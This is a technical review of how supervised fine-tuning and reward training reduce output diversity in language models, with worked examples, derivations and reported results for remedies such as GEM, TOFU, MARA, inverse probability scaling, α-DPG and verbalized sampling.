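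Instruction datasets usually pair each prompt with a single response, so a model has to learn variety from similar prompts that have different responses. It can do this because it generalises between prompts, but if one or two teacher models wrote all the responses, those for similar prompts may not differ much.

### How one target takes probability from the alternatives

Training on a single target lowers the probability of every other token, including good ones. *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with four tokens that have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, where the third is the target. Suppose these are a model's probabilities for the next word after "I like", and the training example is "I like coffee". One training step raises the logit of "coffee" in proportion to one minus its probability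 (1 − 0.2 = 0.8) and lowers the other three logits in proportion to their own probabilities. The table shows the results of repeating this update with a step size of 1.

| Updates | "tea" | "music" | "coffee" | "rain" | Entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 1.28 |
| 1 | 0.26 | 0.22 | 0.43 | 0.09 | 1.26 |
| 2 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.63 | 0.07 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.84 | 0.03 | 0.61 |

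The probability of "tea" falls from 0.40 to 0.07, although no evidence in the data marks it as a bad continuation. The updates get smaller but never stop, because the loss keeps falling as the probability of "coffee" approaches one. Pretraining uses the same loss but causes less narrowing, because its huge body of text contains both "I like tea" and "I like coffee". The updates from these sentences push the probabilities in opposite directions, so the probabilities settle near the frequencies in the text.

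Longer training on a small dataset narrows a model's outputs, as the table suggests. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) tested this by fine-tuning Gemma-2-2B on mathematics and sampling 100 solutions to each GSM8K test problem at different points in SFT. As training went on, the solutions had fewer distinct final answers and fewer distinct sequences of arithmetic operations. Most of the probability ended up on a single line of reasoning for each problem.

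### What is said and how it is said

A set of example responses teaches a model both what to say and how to say it. Springer and colleagues separate the two by treating a response as a choice of content followed by a choice of wording:

P(y | x) = Σ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z)

Here x is the prompt, y is the text of the response and z is its content, such as a story's topic, setting and characters. R is the distribution over contents, Q is the distribution over texts that express a given content, and the sum runs over all contents. Developers want fine-tuning to change Q so that the model answers clearly and follows instructions. But the instruction data also have their own R, which may be much narrower than the one the model learned in pretraining, and SFT trains the model to match both.

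Springer and colleagues first compared base models with their official instruction-tuned versions, which had been through broad post-training. They had Qwen2.5 models (0.5 to 72 billion parameters) and Llama 3 models (1 to 70 billion) write stories, and measured the variety of the stories by the entropy of their content labels. Variety increased with model size among the base models but decreased among the instruction-tuned ones.

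They also tried two ways to recover the variety through prompting. One had the model write down ideas before the story. The other asked for 2, 8 or 32 different stories in the same conversation, so that the model could take account of what it had already written. Asking for several stories helped more, and it stopped variety from declining with size in the Llama models. But neither method made the fine-tuned models' stories as varied as the base models'.

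Meta and Alibaba also used preference training when they made these models, so SFT may not be the only cause of the decline with size. Three smaller models that Springer and colleagues trained with SFT alone show a weaker pattern. The base models' entropy rose with size, and the two larger models lost more of it in fine-tuning than the smallest one, but the fine-tuned models' stories did not become steadily less varied as size increased.

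Across different training lengths and settings, the models that best predicted held-out instruction examples told the least varied stories, and training on more examples reduced variety further. By contrast, Skobelev and colleagues found that more survey data brought their repetitive models closer to human variety. In both studies, the models came to resemble their training data, but the survey data contained many people's answers, while the instruction data apparently contained a narrower range of content.

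Fit, size and training length tend to change together, so Springer and colleagues also varied the data directly. They fine-tuned their largest model on sets of about 200,000 synthetic stories covering 5, 14 or 48 topics. In a separate series, they varied the number of narrator personas from 8 to 23. After ordinary SFT, the model wrote more varied stories when its training stories were more varied. This is good evidence that narrow content in the training data causes narrow content in the output, at least when the model is both trained and tested on stories.

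### Annotation-anchored training

If SFT copies both distributions, one remedy is to train only Q, which Springer and colleagues do with a method they call annotation-anchored training. Before pretraining, another language model writes short tags for each passage, such as its topic, location and characters, and the developers place the tags in front of the passage. The new model learns to produce tags and then text that fits them. During fine-tuning, each example contains a prompt, tags and a response, but the developers compute the loss only on the response. In use, the model first generates tags, drawing on the range it learned in pretraining, and then writes a response to match.

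The table shows the entropy of the content labels for stories.

| Parameters | Base model | Ordinary SFT | Annotation-anchored | Anchored, but without generating tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 6.26 |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 6.48 |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 7.01 |

The method avoided about 85% of the loss in the largest model, 73% in the smallest and 56% in the middle one. The benefit disappeared when the models skipped the tags. Average scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning stayed within about 1.4 points of those for ordinary SFT. Some loss may remain because the tags and the response depend on the same weights, so training on responses can still change which tags the model chooses.

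The method does not work well with an existing base model. When the pretraining data had no tags, the outputs were about as varied as those from ordinary SFT. Writing the tags took about three days on a machine with eight processors, compared with two days to pretrain the largest model on the same hardware. More varied content also does not guarantee a good story. One of the paper's samples begins with a soaring crime rate and "a sudden, alarming decline in the medical field".

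### Ignorance and forgetting

*Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to two causes. In the first, which the paper calls ignorance, the model learns the common patterns in the fine-tuning data and neglects the rare ones. In the second, forgetting, the model loses alternatives it learned in pretraining, such as "tea" in the example above.

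Ignorance makes a model narrower than its fine-tuning data, whereas Springer and colleagues attribute narrow outputs to narrow data. More data of the same kind would help with ignorance but would worsen the problem Springer and colleagues describe. Narrowing from ignorance is not inevitable, because Skobelev and colleagues show that training on a limited sample can leave a model either more or less varied than its data.

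To test their explanation, Klypa and Cherednichenko compared loss functions that should act on each cause. For forgetting, they used GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximization), which Li and colleagues designed to limit how much SFT lowers the probability of other tokens. In GEM's simplest form, each update lowers only the probability of the most probable token, and the updates stop once the target ranks first. With very small steps, the example would end with "tea", "music" and "coffee" at about 0.30 each and "rain" still at 0.10.

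The practical version of GEM is more gradual. It sharpens the model's probabilities by dividing the logits by β, which Li and colleagues set to 0.7, and then lowers the logits in proportion to the sharpened probabilities. In the first update, the weight on "rain" falls from 0.10 to 0.06 and the weight on "tea" rises from 0.40 to 0.46. The logits of unlikely tokens fall less, which protects alternatives the model learned in pretraining that are missing from the new data.

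Klypa and Cherednichenko proved that GEM is equivalent to applying ordinary cross-entropy to a sharpened version of the model's distribution. Training aims to match the sharpened distribution to the data, which leaves the model's actual distribution flatter than the data. If one continuation occurs 90% of the time in the data and another 10%, an ideal GEM model would give them probabilities of 82% and 18%. In theory, sampling from an ideally trained ordinary model at a temperature of 1.43 would give the same result. In practice, the two methods differ because fine-tuning stops well before either ideal. When there is only one target, the practical version of GEM also keeps moving its probability towards one.

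For ignorance, Klypa and Cherednichenko used focal loss, which computer vision researchers developed for datasets with rare categories. It multiplies the usual loss by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the probability of the correct token and γ sets the strength of the effect. This changes the size of each update by a factor of

g(p, γ) = (1 − p)^γ − γp(1 − p)^(γ−1) ln p

When γ is 2, the factor is 0.03 for a token with a probability of 0.9 and 1.16 for one with a probability of 0.2. Training therefore concentrates on tokens the model does not yet predict well.

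Their method, tempered focal loss (TOFU), combines the two by multiplying the GEM update by this factor. They calculate the factor from the original probabilities because the sharpened ones would make unlikely tokens look even less likely and give too much weight to the hardest examples.

### How well the alternative losses work

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback, a broad set of instructions with responses from several models. The entropy of the model's output was 0.42 with ordinary cross-entropy and 0.76 with GEM. Two standard remedies for overfitting, weight decay and random noise in the input, gave entropies of 0.41 and 0.43. On the HumanEval programming test, the model solved 75.5% of problems at least once in 100 attempts with cross-entropy and 82.5% with GEM, although the success rate for a single attempt was almost the same. GEM also reduced the average drop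 in score on six general benchmarks from 1.5 points to 0.3.

Klypa and Cherednichenko ran a wider comparison, training six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, another broad set of instructions. They measured how many words and phrases the responses to the same prompt shared, and a language model judge rated quality from 0 to 5. The table gives the results for Mistral's 12-billion-parameter base model.

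| Training | Overlap, stories | Quality, stories | Overlap, short instructions | Quality, short instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 11.4 | 3.9 | 12.7 | 3.8 |
| Cross-entropy | 22.5 | 4.8 | 44.5 | 4.2 |
| Focal loss | 16.8 | 4.7 | 29.3 | 4.1 |
| GEM | 14.3 | 4.6 | 27.7 | 4.1 |
| TOFU | 12.7 | 4.6 | 21.2 | 4.0 |

Cross-entropy increased the overlap in every case except stories from Qwen3 8B, whose earlier post-training made it attempt step-by-step reasoning even before this training. TOFU gave less overlap than GEM or focal loss in all six models, with slightly lower quality than cross-entropy. It also scored highest on NoveltyBench, a test that counts responses with different meanings. Low overlap alone is not enough. Another loss, λ-PR, cut the Mistral model's overlap on short instructions to 2.9, but the model's quality fell to 2.0.

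These results do not separate the two causes as cleanly as the researchers suggest. Once a token's probability is high, focal loss nearly stops raising it, and so nearly stops lowering the probabilities of the alternatives. Its benefit could therefore come from less forgetting, more weight on rare patterns, or both. A researcher could separate these effects by counting how often the output contains rare patterns from the fine-tuning data and how often it contains patterns learned only in pretraining.

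The advantage is less clear for narrow fine-tuning on mathematics. Klypa and Cherednichenko trained three math models on 100,000 problems with worked solutions. In all nine combinations of model and test, models trained with TOFU found at least one correct answer to more problems than those trained with cross-entropy. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on GSM8K, the share of problems with at least one correct answer rose from 81.7% to 88.0%, but the average success rate of individual attempts fell from 60.1% to 46.8%. That trade-off is worthwhile for someone who can check many attempts but not for someone who reads a single answer. On GSM8K, GEM raised the average success rate of all three models, but they solved fewer problems overall.

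### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Changing the loss function does not add content missing from the data. When every example concerns the same subject, that subject can affect how the model processes unrelated text. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) examined 33 narrowly trained models, including some trained on false facts about baking and others on risky financial advice. They gave each model 10,000 passages of ordinary web text and recorded its activations, the internal numbers a model computes as it processes text. They then subtracted the activations the same model produced before narrow training and averaged the differences over the first few tokens.

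These averages contained information about the training subject, even though the web text was unrelated to it. When the researchers amplified the difference and added it to a model's activations, the model wrote text similar to its training data. For example, a model trained on financial advice wrote about high-growth stocks when asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. An automated investigator based on GPT-5 used the differences to identify the general training subject of 91% of the models. Without the differences, it identified 39%, even when it asked the models ten times as many questions.

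Minder and colleagues suspected overfitting. If all the examples share a subject, a model can lower its loss by representing that subject all the time. They tested this in three models by restoring the original activations along the direction in which fine-tuning had shifted them. Predictions of the fine-tuning data got worse in all three. Predictions of general text improved in two, as overfitting would imply, but the result for the third was unclear. Training on a somewhat wider domain left a weaker trace than narrow training did, and broad chat training left little or no trace.

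Adding general web text to 40,000 training documents about false facts removed most of the effect. As few as 4,000 passages made the traces much weaker, and 80,000 brought the amplified models' output close to normal. The added text can also interfere with the training. In Llama 3.2 1B, the smallest addition eliminated the traces, but the model also learned the false facts less well.

This fits the earlier calculation, in which a share λ of old data preserves a share λ of old behaviour. But the old data in that calculation were alternative answers to the same request. General web text contains few alternative answers to the fine-tuning prompts, so it may preserve the model's behaviour on other subjects better than the variety of its answers on the fine-tuned subject. Minder and colleagues did not measure output diversity. A trace that becomes obvious when amplified may have little effect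 on ordinary answers, and a model biased towards baking could still give many different answers.

### Does narrow data reduce variety elsewhere?

The most direct test would be to train copies of one base model on equally large datasets, some narrow and some broad, and then compare the copies' repeated answers to prompts outside all of the datasets. Such experiments appear to be rare. Several studies vary the breadth of the data but measure something else.

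Schaffelder and Gatt (2025), in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*, fine-tuned two Llama 3.1 chat models on one set of questions, with answers written by a single Llama model, by four different models or by people. They measured how predictable the fine-tuned models' outputs were to the original model, using perplexity, the exponential of the cross-entropy per token. The 8-billion-parameter model's original outputs had a perplexity of 1.30. This fell to 1.26 after training on answers from one model, and rose to 1.38 with answers from four models and 2.68 with human answers.

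Higher perplexity means that the text was less typical of the original model. It doesn't measure variety among the answers, though training on several sources also preserved more variety in wording. The single source was always a Llama model, and in this case it was the same model that the researchers were training, so the benefit of using four models could come from including other model families rather than from the number of sources. All the test questions came from the same collection as the training questions, so the study cannot show whether the results hold for other kinds of questions.

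Two other studies vary the diversity of the training data but do not measure the diversity of the outputs. *What Matters in LLM-generated Data* (2025) varies the diversity of generated training examples for question answering and story completion, and reports how well the trained models predict test data. *Diversity as a Reward* (2025) selects training examples with more or less variety within and between four domains, including mathematics and coding, and reports the trained models' abilities.

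The closest evidence on unrelated prompts comes from the Olmo 3 models trained only on rewards, where narrow training on mathematics left the variety of stories almost unchanged. That result may not carry over to SFT, because reward training reinforces responses the model already produces, while SFT can pull a model towards text it would rarely have written.

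## Why training on rewards concentrates the outputs

Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate a dataset, so its effect on variety depends heavily on what the dataset contains. Training on rewards instead teaches the model to maximize a reward, often minus a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. The policy that scores best on this objective can be derived exactly, so it is possible to check whether a perfectly trained model would still give varied answers.

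### The best policy under a KL penalty

Let r(y) be the reward for a response y, π_ref the reference model and β the strength of the penalty. The goal of training is the policy π that maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖π_ref)

To find it, define a new distribution

π*(y) = π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. Taking logarithms gives r(y) = β ln π*(y) − β ln π_ref(y) + β ln Z. If we substitute this for the reward in the objective, the terms containing π_ref cancel, which leaves

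β ln Z − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The KL divergence in the second term is zero when π equals π* and positive otherwise, so π* is the only optimum. DPO is designed to reach the same policy.

The optimum is the reference model with each probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, an operation known as exponential tilting. Dividing the formula for one response by the formula for another removes Z and gives their relative probability:

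π*(a) / π*(b) = [π_ref(a) / π_ref(b)] × exp([r(a) − r(b)] / β)

Suppose a problem has two correct answers. The reference model gives the common one a probability of 0.08 and the rare one 0.02. The remaining 0.90 goes to wrong answers, which earn a reward of 0. The table shows the optimum in two cases: when both correct answers earn 1, and when the common one earns 1 and the rare one earns 0.7.

| Rewards (common, rare) | β | Common | Rare | Wrong | Common to rare |
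|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | | 0.080 | 0.020 | 0.900 | 4 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 0.186 | 0.046 | 0.768 | 4 to 1 |
| 1, 1 | 0.1 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.0004 | 4 to 1 |
| 1, 0.7 | 1 | 0.188 | 0.035 | 0.777 | 5 to 1 |
| 1, 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.987 | 0.012 | 0.0005 | 80 to 1 |

With equal rewards, the ratio stays at 4 to 1 whatever the value of β. A weaker penalty moves more probability from the wrong answers to the correct ones, but divides it between them in the same ratio. With unequal rewards and a β of 0.1, the rare answer's probability falls from 0.020 before training to 0.012 after, even though it earns 70% of the full reward.

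The same β can have very different effects on different models. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) calculates the β at which 90% of answers would be correct when a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0. This β is 0.23 if the reference model is right 10% of the time, as in the example, and 0.45 if it is right half the time.

### Small differences in reward

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses the ratio formula to argue that diversity loss is often the correct solution to the problem developers set. With β at 0.001, a common value, if two responses are equally probable in the reference model and their rewards differ by 0.1, the higher-scoring one becomes more than 10⁴³ times as probable as the other. Reward models used in RLHF give almost every response a slightly different score, so the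 optimum puts nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response, even if people would barely notice the difference in quality.

A larger β reduces this effect but keeps the policy closer to the reference model, so the policy also retains more of that model's bad answers. GX-Chen and colleagues describe setting β as a choice between rare responses with higher rewards and common responses with lower ones. If the common answer in the example earned 0.7 and the rare one earned 1, the two would be equally probable at a β of 0.22. The rare answer would dominate below that value and the common one above it, with only a narrow range of values keeping both in regular use.

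The argument that training on rewards concentrates the outputs is weaker when correct answers earn equal rewards. An 80/20 split between two correct answers is as varied as the reference model's correct answers were, and the lost probability came from mistakes. The optimum is concentrated only if the reference model already strongly favoured one correct answer. GX-Chen and colleagues count this as a failure because they want every high-reward response to have a high probability, which is a stricter standard than preserving the original variety.

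*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) uses the same formula to reach the opposite conclusion, that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse. It proves that, with the penalty, the optimum gives a nonzero probability to every response that the reference model could produce. The proof is sound, because an exponential is never zero, but a nonzero probability can still be negligible. With a β of 0.01 and rewards of 1 and 0.7, the common answer in the example would be about 43 trillion times as probable as the rare one. At a million answers a second, the rare one would take more than a year to appear, on average.

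The proof also covers an entropy bonus, which is equivalent to a KL penalty with a reference model that assigns every response the same probability. The bonus would remove the common answer's advantage when rewards are equal, but when rewards differ, the exponential factor is the same as before.

### The direction of the KL penalty

The usual penalty uses the mode-seeking direction of the KL divergence. Some developers have therefore tried the mode-covering direction, KL(π_ref‖π). GX-Chen and colleagues show that this changes the optimum to

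π(y) = β π_ref(y) / (Λ − r(y))

where Λ is a number slightly above the highest reward, chosen so that the probabilities sum to one. If two answers earn the same reward, they have the same denominator, so their ratio is again the one in the reference model. In the example with a β of 0.1 and equal rewards, the probabilities are 0.73 for the common answer, 0.18 for the rare one and 0.09 for the wrong ones.

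If the rare answer earns 0.7, its probability falls to 0.006, and the ratio becomes about 140 to 1. At this β, the supposedly mode-covering penalty leaves less variety among the correct answers than the usual penalty does. The order reverses when the penalties are weaker. With a β of 0.001, the ratio is about 15,000 to 1 under the mode-covering penalty and more than 10¹³⁰ to 1 under the usual one, so nobody would see the rare answer in ordinary use under either.

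The intuition about mode-seeking and mode-covering comes from fitting a simple distribution, such as a single bell curve, to a target with several peaks. The bell curve can't match the target, so the direction of the divergence determines whether it covers one peak or spreads over all of them. A policy flexible enough to match the target exactly would do so with either direction. Adding the covering divergence to a reward as a penalty also differs from minimising it towards a good target. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that the resulting updates are not, in general, the same as the updates for minimising a covering divergence towards any fixed target.

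### Raising the rewards of rare answers

If the optimum is too concentrated, developers can change the reward so that a different policy becomes optimal. GX-Chen and colleagues propose mode anchored reward augmentation (MARA). Among the sampled responses whose reward reaches a threshold, MARA picks the one that the reference model finds most probable as an anchor, z. It then replaces the reward of every response y above the threshold with

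r(z) + β [ln π_ref(z) − ln π_ref(y)]

The extra term cancels the effect of the reference model's unequal probabilities. In the example, the common answer's reward stays at 1 and the rare answer's becomes 1 + 0.1 × ln 4, or about 1.139. At the optimum, each answer then has a probability of almost exactly 0.5. The same happens if the rare answer's original reward was 0.7, provided the threshold is no higher than 0.7.

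In a narrow test, GX-Chen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to output either 1 or 2, with a reward of 1 for either number in the right format. All but one of the ordinary runs collapsed onto a single number, mostly 1, which the model already preferred. With MARA, many runs produced the two numbers about equally often and still learned the format. Under the formula, equal rewards should have preserved the original ratio in the ordinary runs. Unless that ratio was already extreme, those runs became more concentrated than their objective required, so the training process must have contributed to the collapse.

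In the second, broader test, the researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B on a sample of real chatbot conversations, using a learned reward model. They compared MARA with two standard algorithms, GRPO and RLOO, which both score each response against others to the same prompt. The table shows scores on a separate set of prompts, with rewards from a second reward model. The last column counts responses that differ in kind.

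| Training | Reward | Lexical diversity (EAD) | Semantic diversity | Distinct responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.17 | 0.413 | 0.220 | 4.01 |
| GRPO | 1.32 | 0.497 | 0.193 | 3.96 |
| RLOO | 1.28 | 0.514 | 0.192 | 3.88 |
| MARA, usual KL direction | 1.45 | 0.543 | 0.186 | 4.14 |
| MARA, opposite direction | 1.60 | 0.568 | 0.193 | 4.62 |

MARA increased the variety of wording but recovered none of the lost semantic diversity. This may be because its target counts every good text as a separate answer, so an idea that the model can phrase in a thousand ways would get a thousand times the probability of an idea with only one phrasing. MARA also relies more heavily on the reward model, because the largest bonuses go to the high-scoring responses with the lowest probability under the reference model. Some of those may be nonsense that the reward model has scored too highly.

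In a third test, on a model that designs drug molecules, MARA found slightly more distinct high-scoring molecules than the standard method (6,834 compared with 6,569 on one task). Broader measures of structural diversity did not consistently improve.

### Training without a KL penalty

Many developers of reasoning models now leave out the KL penalty, as the Allen Institute for AI did for the Olmo 3 Think line. If correct answers then earn a reward of 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the objective is the share of answers that are correct. Dymetman points out that this leaves the choice between correct answers open. When a question has two correct answers, a model that always gives the more common one scores the same as a model that splits its answers 80/20 or 50/50 between them.

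Gradient ascent, the procedure that adjusts the model in small steps towards a higher score, is not neutral in the same way. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a simplified model with one logit for each possible outcome. They found that the ratio between two outcomes i and j changes at the rate

d/dt ln(pᵢ / pⱼ) = pᵢaᵢ − pⱼaⱼ

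where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, meaning its reward minus the model's current average reward. In the example, the average reward at the start is 0.10, so both correct answers have an advantage of 0.90. Multiplying by their probabilities gives 0.072 for the common answer and 0.018 for the rare one. The common answer grows faster because the model samples it more often, and as it grows, the model samples it more often still.

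We can follow this equation through training by treating all the wrong answers as one outcome. The ratio rises from 4 to 1 at the start to about 10 to 1 when half the answers are correct, 27 to 1 at 90% and 88 to 1 at 99%. When rewards are equal, this growth is slower than the exponential growth Sinha and colleagues describe, because the advantage of a correct answer approaches zero as accuracy approaches 100%. Reaching 99.9% takes about eight times as long as reaching 99%, and the ratio only triples between those two points.

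Sinha and colleagues attribute the collapse to the objective. They are right when the rewards are unequal, since always giving the best answer earns the highest average reward. When the rewards are equal, any mix of answers earns the same average, so the concentration comes from the updates. A KL penalty would counteract this drift because its optimum keeps the ratio at 4 to 1, though Sinha and colleagues argue that developers would have to tune the penalty carefully.

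Their remedy, inverse probability scaling, divides each reward by the current probability of the outcome. This cancels the advantage of being common, and the probabilities settle in proportion to the rewards:

pᵢ = rᵢ / Σ rₖ

With equal rewards, the two answers in the example would each have a probability of 0.5. With rewards of 1 and 0.7, they would have probabilities of 0.59 and 0.41, whereas the optimum with a KL penalty had a ratio of 80 to 1. But proportional sampling can also give mediocre answers too much probability. If one answer earned 1 and a hundred others earned 0.1 each, the best answer would get only 9% of the probability. The method therefore suits tasks where unacceptable answers earn rewards close to zero.

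The algorithm estimates each outcome's probability from its frequency in a group of samples, then divides the reward by that estimate. If 12 of 16 samples reach one correct answer and four reach another, a reward of 1 becomes 1.33 for the first answer and 4 for the second. Sinha and colleagues added this step to GRPO and tested it on HypoSpace, a benchmark in which several hypotheses fit the same observations and researchers know the full list. The table shows the percentage of valid hypotheses that samples from the trained model recovered. All three HypoSpace tasks are narrow. FlowRL is an earlier method that is also designed to match probabilities to rewards.

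| Task | GRPO | FlowRL | GRPO with inverse probability scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal graphs | 16.0 | 12.8 | 43.9 |
| Three-dimensional structures | 31.6 | 26.9 | 90.0 |
| Logical rules for DNA interactions | 9.5 | 10.7 | 60.7 |

These gains are large, but the method is sensitive to its settings. On causal graphs, recovery ranged from 18% to 44% depending on the group size and the limit on very small probability estimates, and larger groups were not always better. The method also requires outcomes that a program can count. Essays are almost never identical, so each would count as a separate outcome with the same frequency, and the scaling would have no effect unless someone first sorted the essays into types.

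A separate experiment on a grid shows that a model can vary its outcomes without varying how it reaches them. Two goals earned the same reward, but 35 paths led to the first and only seven to the second. After GRPO training, the policy went to the first goal nearly every time, even with an entropy bonus. With inverse probability scaling, it visited both about equally often but still used only a few of the paths to each.

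Sinha and colleagues also report a large improvement on molecules. For one reward function, their method found 1,478 high-scoring molecules in 5,000 evaluations, while the standard method found one. GX-Chen and colleagues tested the same standard method on a reward function of the same name, and it found 100 such molecules in about 1,400 evaluations. The size of the improvement may therefore depend on how each group set up the baseline.

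### Models that cannot represent the ideal policy

Suppose correct answers get a reward of 1 and wrong answers get 0. As the KL penalty weakens toward zero, the probability of wrong answers under the optimal model approaches zero, while correct answers keep their relative probabilities, which gives 0.8 and 0.2 in the example. Dymetman calls this limit the filtered model. Sampling from the reference model and discarding every wrong answer gives the same distribution.

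A real model may be unable to represent the filtered model's distribution. It generates one token at a time, so to match that distribution it would have to estimate accurately, at every step, how likely each continuation is to end in a correct answer. Memorising one correct answer is much easier. The objective then ranks imperfect policies, and when β is small, it ranks them mainly by accuracy.

Dymetman illustrates this with two policies for a problem with three correct answers. One gives correct answers 93% of the time, in the same proportions as the filtered model. The other gives correct answers 98% of the time, but 88% of its output is a single answer. When β is below about 0.06, the second policy scores higher because its five-point gain in accuracy outweighs its loss of variety.

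He also built a toy language model to show the effect in training. It generates sequences of three tokens from a vocabulary of three, and a sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match. Nine of the 27 possible sequences are therefore correct. The trained model's only input is the previous token, so it generates the last token without access to the first. With a β of 0.2, 97% of its output consisted of the three sequences that repeat a single token. With a β of 0.1, 97% of its output was the sequence 0-0-0.

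The restriction forces some concentration. To be correct every time, a model that sees only the middle token must always pair that token with the same first token, so it can produce at most three of the nine correct sequences. But it could still produce three by always beginning and ending with 0 and varying the middle token. This would be just as accurate as producing a single sequence and closer to the reference model, so it would score higher. The training procedure therefore failed to find the optimum when it collapsed onto one sequence. Dymetman reports that collapse also occurs in an unrestricted version of the model that can represent the filtered distribution, and he describes his general argument as a qualitative prediction rather than a guarantee.

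In *Whatever Remains Must Be True*, Kruszewski, Erbacher, Dymetman and colleagues (2026) argue that the filtered model is the right target and that diversity is lost because of the way reward training approaches it. Their method, α-DPG, trains directly towards the filtered model, using a setting α to adjust the divergence from mode-covering at 0 to mode-seeking at 1.

They tested the new method in a narrow setting, training a 7-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 theorems whose proofs the proof assistant Lean can check. They measured precision, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, and coverage, the chance that at least one of 256 attempts does. Ordinary GRPO greatly raised precision, but once both models had 16 attempts at each theorem, the starting model solved more of them. On one theorem, the GRPO model wrote the same proof 16 times. With α at 0.25, the new method had the best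 coverage of any method tested and was still more precise than the starting model. With α close to 1, it behaved much like GRPO.

The GRPO runs used no KL penalty by default, and adding one with a β of 0.1 preserved more coverage, so comparing α-DPG with GRPO doesn't isolate the effect of the divergence. Comparing different values of α within α-DPG gives cleaner evidence that the divergence matters. This is compatible with GX-Chen and colleagues' result on KL direction, because α-DPG minimises a covering divergence towards a target that already excludes wrong answers, whereas GX-Chen and colleagues examined a covering penalty added to a reward. The two groups do disagree about the target. Kruszewski and colleagues would accept an 80/20 split between two correct answers, but GX-Chen and colleagues want 50/50. Neither paper's experiments can settle which split is better, because that depends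 on whether the reference model's preferences are useful.

Other researchers have tried changing the divergence or the reference model. *The Choice of Divergence* (2026) argues that the field has neglected alternatives to the usual KL penalty. *SAGE* (2026) keeps the reward unchanged and reshapes the reference distribution, which changes the starting ratio in the formula. It reports improvements in mathematics for both single and multiple attempts.

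### Raters' preference for familiar text

Preference training has an additional source of concentration in the judgments themselves. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that raters favour text that seems familiar, which they call typicality bias. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things they have seen before and to trust statements that are easy to read. A base model's probability for a text is a rough measure of how typical it is, so Zhang and colleagues write the reward as

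r(y) = r_true(y) + α ln π_ref(y)

where r_true is the real quality of the response and α is the strength of the bias. Inserting this into the formula for the optimum gives

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y)^(1 + α/β) × exp(r_true(y)/β)

The bias raises the reference probabilities to a power greater than one, much as lowering the temperature does. If α and β are both 0.1, the power is 2, and two equally good answers with a ratio of 4 to 1 end up at 16 to 1. If β is 0.02, with α still at 0.1, the power is 6 and the ratio is about 4,000 to 1. Without the bias, the ratio would stay at 4 to 1, so a small bias toward familiar answers can decide between answers of equal quality. Skobelev and colleagues add that collecting more preferences would not solve the problem, because a reward model that captured them perfectly would capture the bias too.

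To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. Across 6,874 pairs of responses to the same prompt with equal correctness ratings, raters tended to find the more typical response more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 when Llama 3.1 405B supplied the probabilities and 0.65 with GLM 4.5, another base model. Both results are very unlikely to be due to chance.

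These estimates are hard to apply, partly because equally correct responses can differ in quality. The more predictable one may also be clearer or better organised, which would give raters good reason to prefer it. The estimates also use the log-probability per token, while the formula for the optimum uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, an α of 0.57 per token corresponds to only 0.0057 in the formula. With a β of 0.1, the power would then be 1.06, which barely changes the ratio. With a β of 0.001, it would be 6.7. There is good evidence for the bias, but its effect on a real model depends on response length, reward scale and the strength of the penalty.

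### Verbalized sampling

Zhang and colleagues' remedy, verbalized sampling, changes only the prompt. A model that has collapsed onto the most typical response to "Tell me a joke about coffee" will keep telling the same joke. But if the user asks for five jokes, the most typical response is a list of five different ones. Verbalized sampling also asks the model to give a probability for each joke, on the theory that the most typical response to such a request resembles the range of jokes the model saw in pretraining. The user can also ask for unusual jokes, for example by requiring every probability to be below 0.10.

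Zhang and colleagues tested the method on ten models with broad post-training, including GPT-4.1, Claude 4 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1. They used 100 prompts each for poems, stories and jokes, and collected 30 responses per prompt, five at a time. Semantic diversity was 1.6 to 2.1 times as high as with a direct request. Larger models gained more than smaller ones. The basic version of the method lowered quality somewhat, especially in the smaller models. Human raters also scored how different the responses in each pair were, from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar).

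| Task | Direct request | Request for a list | Verbalized sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 1.90 | 2.07 | 2.39 |
| Stories | 2.74 | 2.76 | 3.06 |
| Jokes | 1.83 | 2.93 | 3.01 |

For jokes, nearly all of the improvement came from asking for a list. The probabilities seem to have helped more with poems and stories. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request for all the answers, using simple questions with many valid answers. When each model could give up to 1,000 answers, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model covered 97.8% of the valid answers with verbalized sampling and 96.5% with the plain request. GPT-4o covered 92.2% with verbalized sampling and 94.1% with the plain request. For questions like these, asking for probabilities gave no consistent benefit.

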